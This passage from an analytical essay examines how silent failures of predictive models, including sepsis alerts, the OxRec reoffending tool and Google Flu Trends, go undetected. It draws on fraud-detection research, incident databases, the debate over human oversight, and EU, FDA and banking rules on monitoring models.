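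Companies' own management revealed about 30% of the frauds, mostly after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. In the other 152 cases, no single group dominated. Employees exposed 17% of them, short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) 14.5%, financial analysts about 14%, journalists 13%, regulators of the company's industry 13% and auditors 10.5%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, exposed only 7%.

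Whether outsiders notice more often depends partly on who counts as an outsider. Dyck and colleagues count employees as external to corporate governance, though a hospital would regard its nurses as insiders. If employees are counted as insiders, then insiders exposed roughly 42% of the 216 frauds they studied.

Journalists' share of the cases rises from 13% to 24% when the cases are weighted by fines and settlements, because journalists mostly exposed big frauds. If the same is true of models, journalists will tend to uncover large failures at well-known companies and will rarely uncover a model's gradual decline at a small hospital.

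Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see frauds that nobody caught, or that companies caught so early that they never became public. They call their figure for internal detection "undoubtedly a vast under-estimate" and leave internally detected frauds out of most of their analysis.

Soltes (2019) saw some of the hidden cases by obtaining confidential records from several large multinational companies for *The Frequency of Corporate Misconduct*. In 2017, three of these companies confirmed an average of 128 cases of misconduct each, while the broadest public database listed an average of two, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*. If those two were among the 128, about 1.6% of the cases were public, which is close to the 1% in the invented example.

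The comparison somewhat overstates how secretive companies are. The three companies that agreed to share their records may not be typical, and the 128 cases probably include many that were too small to interest a regulator. Still, a researcher with only the public database would have missed nearly everything these companies had found out about themselves.

### Estimating how much nobody finds

A company's internal records don't include failures it missed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud goes undetected by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, about a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients. These companies had to find new auditors, while journalists, short sellers and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

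The method makes two assumptions. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies, and after it, the extra scrutiny exposed all the fraud at Andersen's former clients. The share of companies caught is the share that commit fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. Dividing the share caught among other companies by the share caught among former Andersen clients gives

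$$\frac{\Pr(\text{fraud}) \times \Pr(\text{caught} \mid \text{fraud})}{\Pr(\text{fraud}) \times 1} = \Pr(\text{caught} \mid \text{fraud})$$

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out, leaving the chance that a fraud comes to light under ordinary scrutiny.

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. One of their measures was how many companies had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors. The published totals and ratio imply that 51 former Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 other companies (4.9%) had to do so. Dividing the second rate by the first puts the chance of detection at about 0.34. For frauds that auditors detected, the implied counts are 7 and 14, which give 0.29. Combining the two measures gives a best estimate of 0.33 (95% confidence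 interval 0.24 to 0.45), which means that about two out of three frauds stay hidden in normal times.

Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than others, using eight measures from 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that those clients had committed more fraud. When they repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

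If the scrutiny missed some fraud at the former Andersen clients, the true chance of detection is lower than a third. It could also be higher, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that others would have considered unnecessary. The estimate for auditor-detected fraud also depends on very few cases. If two of the seven cases at former Andersen clients had stayed hidden, the estimate would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29.

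### Whether the method would work for models

The one-third figure for fraud does not carry over to predictive models. At least one insider, the person who committed it, knows about a fraud, while a silent model failure may be unknown to everyone inside. Fraud is also deliberately hidden, while model drift is not. These differences would shift the figure in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether one third is too high or too low for models.

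The method could apply here if some models suddenly came under close scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their quality. For example, a vendor might go bankrupt because of a bad property deal, forcing the hospitals it supplied to test every model they had bought from it before another company took over support. Researchers could compare the failures those hospitals found with the failures found at similar hospitals using other vendors' models.

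Most real triggers would be less suitable. A scandal over one bad model would draw attention to the vendor's other models, which might well be worse than average. The pandemic made hospitals look harder at their models, but it also caused some of the failures. The 2015 change in American diagnosis codes had the same problem, and it affected all hospitals at once, leaving no comparison group.

A regulator could better estimate how often operators notice failures by testing models chosen at random. Suppose it picks 200 of 400 similar models, tests them against outcome data, and finds that 40 have failed. Because the selection was random, the other 200 should include about 40 failures too. If their operators find 10 over the same period, the estimated chance that an operator notices a failure is 10 out of 40, or 25%. This requires operators to report the failures they find, at least to the regulator,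 and to use the same definition of failure as the regulator.

The regulator could also ask the operators of the 40 failed models for any internal records of the problem from before the test. This would separate failures nobody had noticed from those someone had noticed but not disclosed, which the Andersen method cannot do.

The Dutch Inspectorate's review of the probation service was a small step in this direction, since no suspicion of wrong numbers had prompted it. But it covered only four tools, far too few to estimate a rate, at one service that the Inspectorate had not picked at random.

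### What incident databases record

AI incident databases do not appear to record systematically who discovered each failure. According to Richards and colleagues, each entry in the AI Incident Database covers the incident, its developers, deployers and victims, and the reports that people submitted. Under the database's guide, editors should record the date of the event or, failing that, of the earliest harm, rather than the date when someone recognised the problem.

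Studies of these databases have measured who responds and who discloses, rather than who noticed the failures. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found 163 reports that editors had tagged as official responses from developers or deployers, but only five were actually official responses. For the Epic sepsis model, the tagged response was just a quotation from a company spokesperson.

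Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents from three databases with the filings that listed companies submit to the SEC. The companies had reported the incident themselves in 33 cases, or 1.7%. The selection argument depends on how often companies publish the failures they notice, which could differ from this figure in either direction. The databases rely on media coverage, so they miss failures that a company noticed and kept quiet, and the real rate could be lower. But companies may also acknowledge an incident in a blog post or a research paper without mentioning it to investors, which would make the rate higher.

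The databases are also poorly suited to silent failures. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit cases after happening to read an article about them. Articles are usually about a specific event with an identifiable victim, and a gradual decline in a model's performance has neither, even though the harm across many hospitals could be large.

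Companies' internal logs are more informative. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, which include how each incident was discovered. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in services built on generative AI (models that produce text or images), compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors caught the rest. Of the incidents the monitors detected, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those people reported.

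A record like Microsoft's could settle who notices first, but the published figures don't. Chen and colleagues count reports from Microsoft's engineers and its customers together, so readers can't tell how many came from outside. Most of the serious incidents were also easy to notice, such as slow responses or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output from a model that seemed to be running normally, and users often reported those, as they did with Claude. Like any incident log, Microsoft's also leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

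### Access and motive

In most of the known cases, the operators could have noticed the failure, because they had access to the data or the formula that exposed it. But this is partly a selection effect, since a failure that nobody could have noticed never became a known case. Where outcomes take years to arrive, as in breast screening, better monitoring of accuracy would not help in the meantime.

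People who are able to notice a failure may also have no reason to look for one. Among the exposed frauds, people with inside information were about 15 percentage points more likely to be the ones who exposed a fraud, though this advantage disappeared when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to the bigger cases. Auditors had inside access and a professional duty, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the 152 frauds. They had little to gain from doing so. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who had audited a fraudulent company without exposing it.

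Rewards and duties seem to affect who exposes fraud. In health care, where an employee who reports fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The scandals had also frightened auditors, so the standards may not explain the whole increase.

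An operator's motives differ from those of a fraudulent company. A hospital gains nothing from a sepsis model that misses patients, so it has no reason to hide the failure from itself, although the manager who bought the model might. But it has only a weak reason to look for failures, because testing takes staff time and the people harmed by an undetected failure are patients. Zillow lost money on its own model's errors and closed the programme within months. The probation service used OxRec for seven years, and the tool's errors cost it nothing. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the evidence from fraud.

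### What an operator's silence is worth

The original argument fails because outsiders did not clearly notice first and because nobody knows whether the known cases are typical. The OxRec case still establishes a weaker claim, that an operator can have the data, the authority and years of time and miss a failure. Selection effects don't weaken this claim, because one example is enough to disprove the idea that operators with access will always notice. How often operators miss such failures is unknown.

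This also means the public learns almost nothing from an operator's silence, even if operators monitor their models well. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the invented example occur among 10,000 models, and operators notice 800 of the failures and announce 8. Operators have then announced nothing about the other 9,992 models, and 992 of those have failed. That is 9.9%, compared with 10% of all the models.

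Operators know much more. Assuming no false alarms, they have noticed nothing wrong with 9,200 models, of which 200 (2.2%) have failed. Better monitoring would lower the 2.2%, but the 9.9% would hardly change unless operators also published more of what they found.

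## What the cases imply for human oversight

Many laws try to limit the damage from a faulty model by placing a person between its output and the decision. A probation officer reads OxRec's percentage before advising a court, and a nurse reads a sepsis score before calling a doctor. The reviewer can catch some individual errors. A nurse may know, for example, that a patient is breathing fast because he has just climbed the stairs. But measuring a model's accuracy requires comparing many outputs with their outcomes, and the reviewer sees one output at a time, usually before the outcome is known.

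Learning the outcome of one case doesn't help much either. In the invented hospital, the new treatment lowered the true risk of patients with a score of 60% to 30%. One of these patients staying well is only weak evidence of a failure, because 70% of them stay well when the scores are wrong and 40% when the scores are right. The hospital therefore has to assign someone to count correct alerts over many cases. In a month with 200 alerts, that person would find about 60 correct ones instead of 120, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

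The count can't replace the reviewer because it doesn't show which patient has the wrong score. A hospital needs both, but most of the laws and debate concern the reviewer.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes on its own, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can escape such a rule by having an employee approve every output without looking at it. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

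Green's first objection is that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and more often when the defendant is Black. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and several experiments found that explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. But agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which Green considers harder than predicting unaided.

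The other objection is that if a law presents the reviewer as a safeguard, an agency could adopt a poor algorithm and hold the reviewer responsible when it fails. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%.

OxRec fits this criticism well. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) point out in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") that the Act would prohibit the tool if no human took part in the assessment. The probation officer's involvement therefore makes its use lawful, even though officers could not see that the software had swapped its formulas. In law the officer was a check on the tool, but according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, officers used its result as a kind of "mirror" to test their own professional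 judgement.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show by experiment that staff can oversee it as proposed. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council votes on each department's request.

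Such a review would stop some bad purchases, but it happens before adoption, and a model that passes can drift the following year. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, mainly to see how staff use the algorithm, for example by tracking overrides for racial disparities. Such monitoring would not have exposed the swap in OxRec. Reviewing the source code before launch might have, if the reviewers had read the service's own software as well as the published formula.

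### Replies to Green

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) is the best-developed reply. It accepts much of the evidence, but describes the research as mixed and lists four conditions a reviewer must meet to succeed. The reviewer must be able to change the system's behavior or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for example), and want to reduce the risk.

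These conditions help explain why oversight failed differently in different places. Australia's aged-care assessors could see doubtful results but had no power to change them. A nurse in Michigan could ignore an alert but did not know how often the alerts were wrong. Sterz and colleagues also argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. So a reviewer who could not have known about a failure is not to blame for it, which supports Green's complaint about Detroit.

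Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful than Green that better design can help. In one method they describe, the computer offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%, and the person picks from the list. On some tasks, people who chose from such a list did better than people with a free choice. That probability is estimated from past cases and holds only while new cases resemble them. Drift can therefore make both the model and this safeguard less reliable without visibly changing the list.

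Neither side says much about monitoring a model's overall performance. Green defines human oversight as judgment when an algorithm makes a specific prediction. Sterz and colleagues allow a wider range of interventions, but write that monitoring a system's performance is not itself part of human oversight, even if the same person does it. Yet their condition about knowledge depends on that monitoring. A nurse can't work out an alert's positive predictive value from the patient in front of her. If the hypothetical hospital displayed last month's value beside each alert, she would see it fall from 60% to 30% and could give the score less weight.

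The University of Wisconsin's health system has tried to make particular people responsible for overseeing its predictive models. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a central committee that sets up a smaller group for each model. The group tests the model on local data before launch and keeps meeting afterwards to check its accuracy, its alarm rate and especially its calibration. By 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments and two retirements, and had kept one model from going live.

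Liao and colleagues take the replacements and retirements as proof that the monitoring works. These changes show that somebody was paying attention, but not that the groups would detect a silent failure. The replacements were upgrades to better versions, and the paper counts a model as retired only if it was working properly and the hospital no longer needed it. One retired model had predicted busy days in an emergency department, and became unnecessary once the hospital raised its daily staffing. The committee may also be unaware of some models, because vendors build them into larger products without advertising them as algorithms.

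Five further measures would make it more likely that someone notices a failure and can act on it.

### Keep an independent measurement running

Anyone could check Google Flu Trends' estimates because the CDC kept collecting doctors' reports. An agency that adopts a model to save money may reasonably question the benefit if it must keep paying for the old figures too.

But a measurement that only has to check a model can be much smaller than one that has to do the model's job. Suppose a network of clinics records 100,000 visits a week, 5% of them for flu-like illness. The standard error of that percentage is

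$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.07 \text{ percentage points}$$

With a tenth of the visits, the sampling error is 0.22 points. Patients at the same clinic tend to fall ill together, which might triple the sampling error to about 0.7 points. The error in Flu Trends' estimates reached about 6 points in January 2013, so a network with a tenth of the clinics would still have revealed it. But the agency would lose local detail, because that network could not check the estimates for every state and city.

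### Check a random sample of cases

Where nobody else collects outcomes, the operator can check some itself. Take a hospital that wants to know how many cases of sepsis its model misses. In the Michigan study, about 5% of the stays without an alert involved sepsis. Suppose that the hospital starts from that figure and has a specialist nurse read the full records of randomly chosen patients who had no alert. Assume that each record takes 20 minutes and that the nurse costs $60 an hour. With the standard used earlier for one nurse's alerts (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of recognising a real change), the work comes to:

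| Sepsis among patients without an alert rises from 5% to | Records to read | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 50 | $3,000 |
| 8% | 383 | 128 | $7,700 |
| 7% | 822 | 274 | $16,400 |
| 6% | 3,120 | 1,040 | $62,400 |

A doubling is cheap to detect, but detecting a rise of one percentage point costs about 20 times as much. Faster detection also costs more. If the hospital reads 383 records over a year, it pays $7,700 and may wait most of the year for an answer. It would have to read 383 records a quarter to get an answer every three months, which would cost about $31,000 a year.

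A small hospital has to read nearly as many records as a large one. This is a serious drawback, because small hospitals are already less likely to test their models. Ten of them could share the work by reading about 38 records each, which works for detecting a fault in the vendor's model. But if the rate doubled to 10% at one hospital and stayed at 5% at the other nine, the combined rate would be only 5.5%, and the group would probably miss the change.

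Predictions are harder to check for patients who do get an alert, because nurses act on the alerts and few hospitals would withhold some at random. A hospital can learn almost as much from changes it wants to make anyway. Suppose it has decided to raise the alert threshold from 6 to 8 because of false alarms. It could start with half of its wards, chosen at random, and compare patients whose highest score was 6 or 7 between the two groups. This would show how such patients fare with and without an alert, while withholding only alerts the hospital had already decided to drop.

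### Connect users' reports to the power to pause

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the surge in alerts, and the university paused the alerts within weeks. The complaints worked because they reached people who could switch the alerts off. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, like a broken stop button. A complaint form is another example if it never reaches anyone with authority over the model.

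The danger is that hospitals will pause models that work. Users mostly report excess alerts, and a few angry messages prove little. The decision depends on how much good the model does when it works and how much harm when it doesn't. Suppose that a working model prevents four serious harms a week, while a failed one causes six by drawing staff away from sicker patients. If the chance that it has failed is p, a pause avoids 6p harms a week and gives up 4(1 − p). Pausing is the better choice when

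$$p > \frac{4}{4+6} = 40\%$$

One nurse's complaint might raise the probability that the model is failing from 5% to 15%, which would justify checking the data that day but not pausing the model. Complaints from ten wards might well justify a pause. Nobody will know the exact numbers, but a hospital can agree in advance on rough ones and on who decides at night whether to pause the model.

A hospital can pause the alerts while the model keeps calculating scores that staff don't see. The hospital can then go on comparing the scores with outcomes, and the comparison is cleaner because nobody is acting on the scores. It also helps to have a substitute ready. The Dutch probation service needed months to prepare for working without OxRec, and could probably have paused it much sooner if it had written a plan at the launch.

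Reporting has to be easy as well. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override, and Green thinks this is worth testing as a way to improve decisions. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may stop overriding a system if they have to file a report afterward. For detecting drift, an "I disagree" button with an optional comment would probably produce more useful data than a form.

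### Give outside researchers access and legal protection

Outsiders often have a reason to check a model that its operators lack, but they have little access to it. STAT and MIT had to build imitations of Epic's model, and Google did not answer Lazer and colleagues' questions about Flu Trends. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing practices from software security for general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone whose products might have the same flaw.

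The last part would have been valuable for the sepsis model. Hundreds of hospitals used it, and each had to find the Michigan paper and decide what it meant for its own wards. Legal protection would achieve less, because a researcher testing a sepsis model needs the scores and records of thousands of patients, which a promise not to sue does not provide. The threat of a lawsuit or a blocked account may be the main obstacle to testing a chatbot, since anyone can test one by typing questions into it.

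Hospitals have good reasons not to hand those records over. But a researcher can send the analysis to a hospital to run on its own data, as in the four-site test of Epic's second version. An outsider could do the same with a willing hospital. The hospital could still decline to publish the results, so the agreement would have to settle publication before anyone sees them.

Outsiders can do some useful checks without access to personal data. If the Dutch probation service had put a copy of its OxRec software online, anyone could have entered an invented person and compared the software's percentage with the result of the published formula. Such a page would probably have done little to help suspects lower their scores, because the formula was already public and most of the inputs, such as age and criminal record, are hard to fake.

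### Use validators with no stake in the result

Banks have worked with this idea for longer than hospitals. *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for "effective challenge" of models. This means that informed people examine a model critically and can get it changed, which depends on their "incentives, competence, and influence". Validators were generally to be staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Banks were to review every model, including those bought from vendors, at least once a year and compare its outputs with real outcomes.

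The 2011 guidance also described validation as an important check in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic. Zillow, though not a bank, was in this position in early 2021, when it was still making money from its wrong forecasts.

Supervisors have since loosened these expectations. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 letter. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the term "effective challenge", and reviewers should still have enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to bring about changes. But the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and the guidance no longer sets a minimum frequency for reviews.

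The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical theory behind it, so Australia's rules-based aged-care tool might not count as a model under this definition.

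The change has some merit, because a separate department can produce careless reviews and the people who built a model usually know its weak points best. The 2011 guidance already let developers do part of the validation if an independent party reviewed it. However, a rule about reporting structure, though cruder, is much easier to enforce. A supervisor can check in an afternoon whom the validators report to, but judging how rigorous their work is takes expertise and time.

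Formal independence may also not be enough. The auditors in Dyck and colleagues' study were formally independent, yet they often lost the client if they exposed a fraud. A hospital's validators would be in a similar position if the manager who bought the model also set their budget. It would help if they reported to a different executive, and if a rule required their results to go to the hospital's board whatever they showed. Neither version of the guidance gives figures on whether banks with independent validators catch more failures, so that benefit is still unproven.

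### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act contains parts of several of these proposals. Four of its articles matter most for a failing model.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Vendor | Design it so that people can understand its limits, spot unexpected performance, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Operator | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it runs, keep its logs, and suspend it and tell the vendor and the authorities if it seems to pose a risk |
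| 72 | Vendor | Collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life |
| 73 | Vendor | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them |

These duties were to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. These uses include predicting whether someone will reoffend. For AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date as 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards before they have to comply. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the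 postponed rules, but the duties in the table concern high-risk systems, so those duties will presumably have little effect before the new dates.

Article 14 covers more than the single-case review that Green criticises, because people who must spot unexpected performance may need to look at totals across cases. It also requires vendors to make reviewers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the Act's focus on vendors neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Having Dutch probation officers enter their own conclusion before they saw OxRec's result would probably have reduced the bias more than warning them about it.

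Article 26 requires operators to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. OxRec predicts reoffending over two years, so an operator that deleted its logs after six months would have no predictions left to compare with the outcomes. For such a tool, the suitable period has to be well over two years.

Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor performance, although the operator usually has the data on outcomes. The vendor must collect relevant data, which operators "may" provide. Operators do have to monitor the system according to the vendor's instructions and pass on relevant information. Much will therefore depend on those instructions. Article 72 could work well if the vendor asks hospitals to report monthly alert counts and outcomes, but if it asks only for error messages, hospitals will have nothing to report when a model fails silently.

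Article 73 is the least suited to gradual failures. It covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights, and applies only when the vendor sees at least a likely link to the AI system. A fall in accuracy is not by itself a serious incident, even across 100,000 patients. If a patient dies after a sepsis model misses the case, the record shows a death from sepsis and nothing that links it to the software.

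The Act's transitional rules also generally exempt high-risk systems already in use when its requirements begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which explains the date the Dutch Inspectorate gave for OxRec. A private company could leave a model unchanged for a decade and remain exempt, even though a model that nobody updates is especially prone to drift.

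### The FDA and models already on the market

The US Food and Drug Administration can regulate software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes from that category some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Whether the agency has jurisdiction therefore depends partly on clinicians' ability to review single recommendations, although they can't detect a decline in accuracy that way.

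For devices that it does regulate, the FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, which leaves the same gap as Article 73. Under guidance from December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can retrain the model within the plan's limits without applying again, which removes one reason for leaving a drifting model alone. In a draft from January 2025, the agency encouraged manufacturers to describe how they would monitor performance after launch. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but did not propose a new requirement.

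Neither the plan for changes nor the draft on monitoring requires a hospital to record outcomes. The FDA has authority mainly over manufacturers, so it faces the same division between vendor and operator as the EU does under Article 72.

### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

All the duties in the EU's AI Act depend on whether a model is an "AI system". The Dutch Inspectorate concluded that OxRec is one, but the probation service disagreed. Bijlsma and colleagues examine the dispute and find that the question is still open.

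Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, and most machine learning models in use today don't. The service's argument that OxRec does not keep learning while in use therefore fails.

The harder question is whether OxRec "infers" from its inputs how to produce its outputs, as the definition requires. The Inspectorate reasoned that it does, because the developers trained the formula on 37,100 Swedish prisoners whose later convictions they knew, as in supervised machine learning. Someone could object that the researchers decided which factors to include and how to combine them, and the computer calculated only the weights. A neural network, by contrast, can discover by itself that young people with many convictions form a separate group.

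Bijlsma and colleagues don't think this difference settles the matter. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists call it machine learning. Whether people call a method statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on their discipline and on whether they want to explain or predict. OxRec was made to predict, and the Act names predictions as a typical output of AI.

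The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading of the Act. They exempt very simple predictions, such as estimating tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but OxRec does more than that. The guidelines are not binding, however, and a court could define inference more narrowly, which would leave OxRec outside the Act. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, another classical method whose structure people chose, so a similar model in a European hospital would raise the same question.

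A broad reading could extend the Act to much of the ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals, which its drafters probably did not intend. But if the Act is read narrowly, it would not protect people from a score that can affect their freedom, in a field it expressly lists as high-risk. Data protection law would still apply to OxRec, and the probation service has already commissioned an assessment under that law.

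The Inspectorate decided that the service's three tools for sex offenders are not AI, because people wrote their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt this distinction, since those rules also come from statistical research, and the exemption for human-made rules seems meant for simple tasks such as filtering a customer list. They add that officers can complete some risk assessment tools on paper, which leaves no "machine-based system" for the Act to regulate. The Act could therefore cover a tool completed on a computer but not the same tool completed on paper, although its predictions would go out of date at the same rate.
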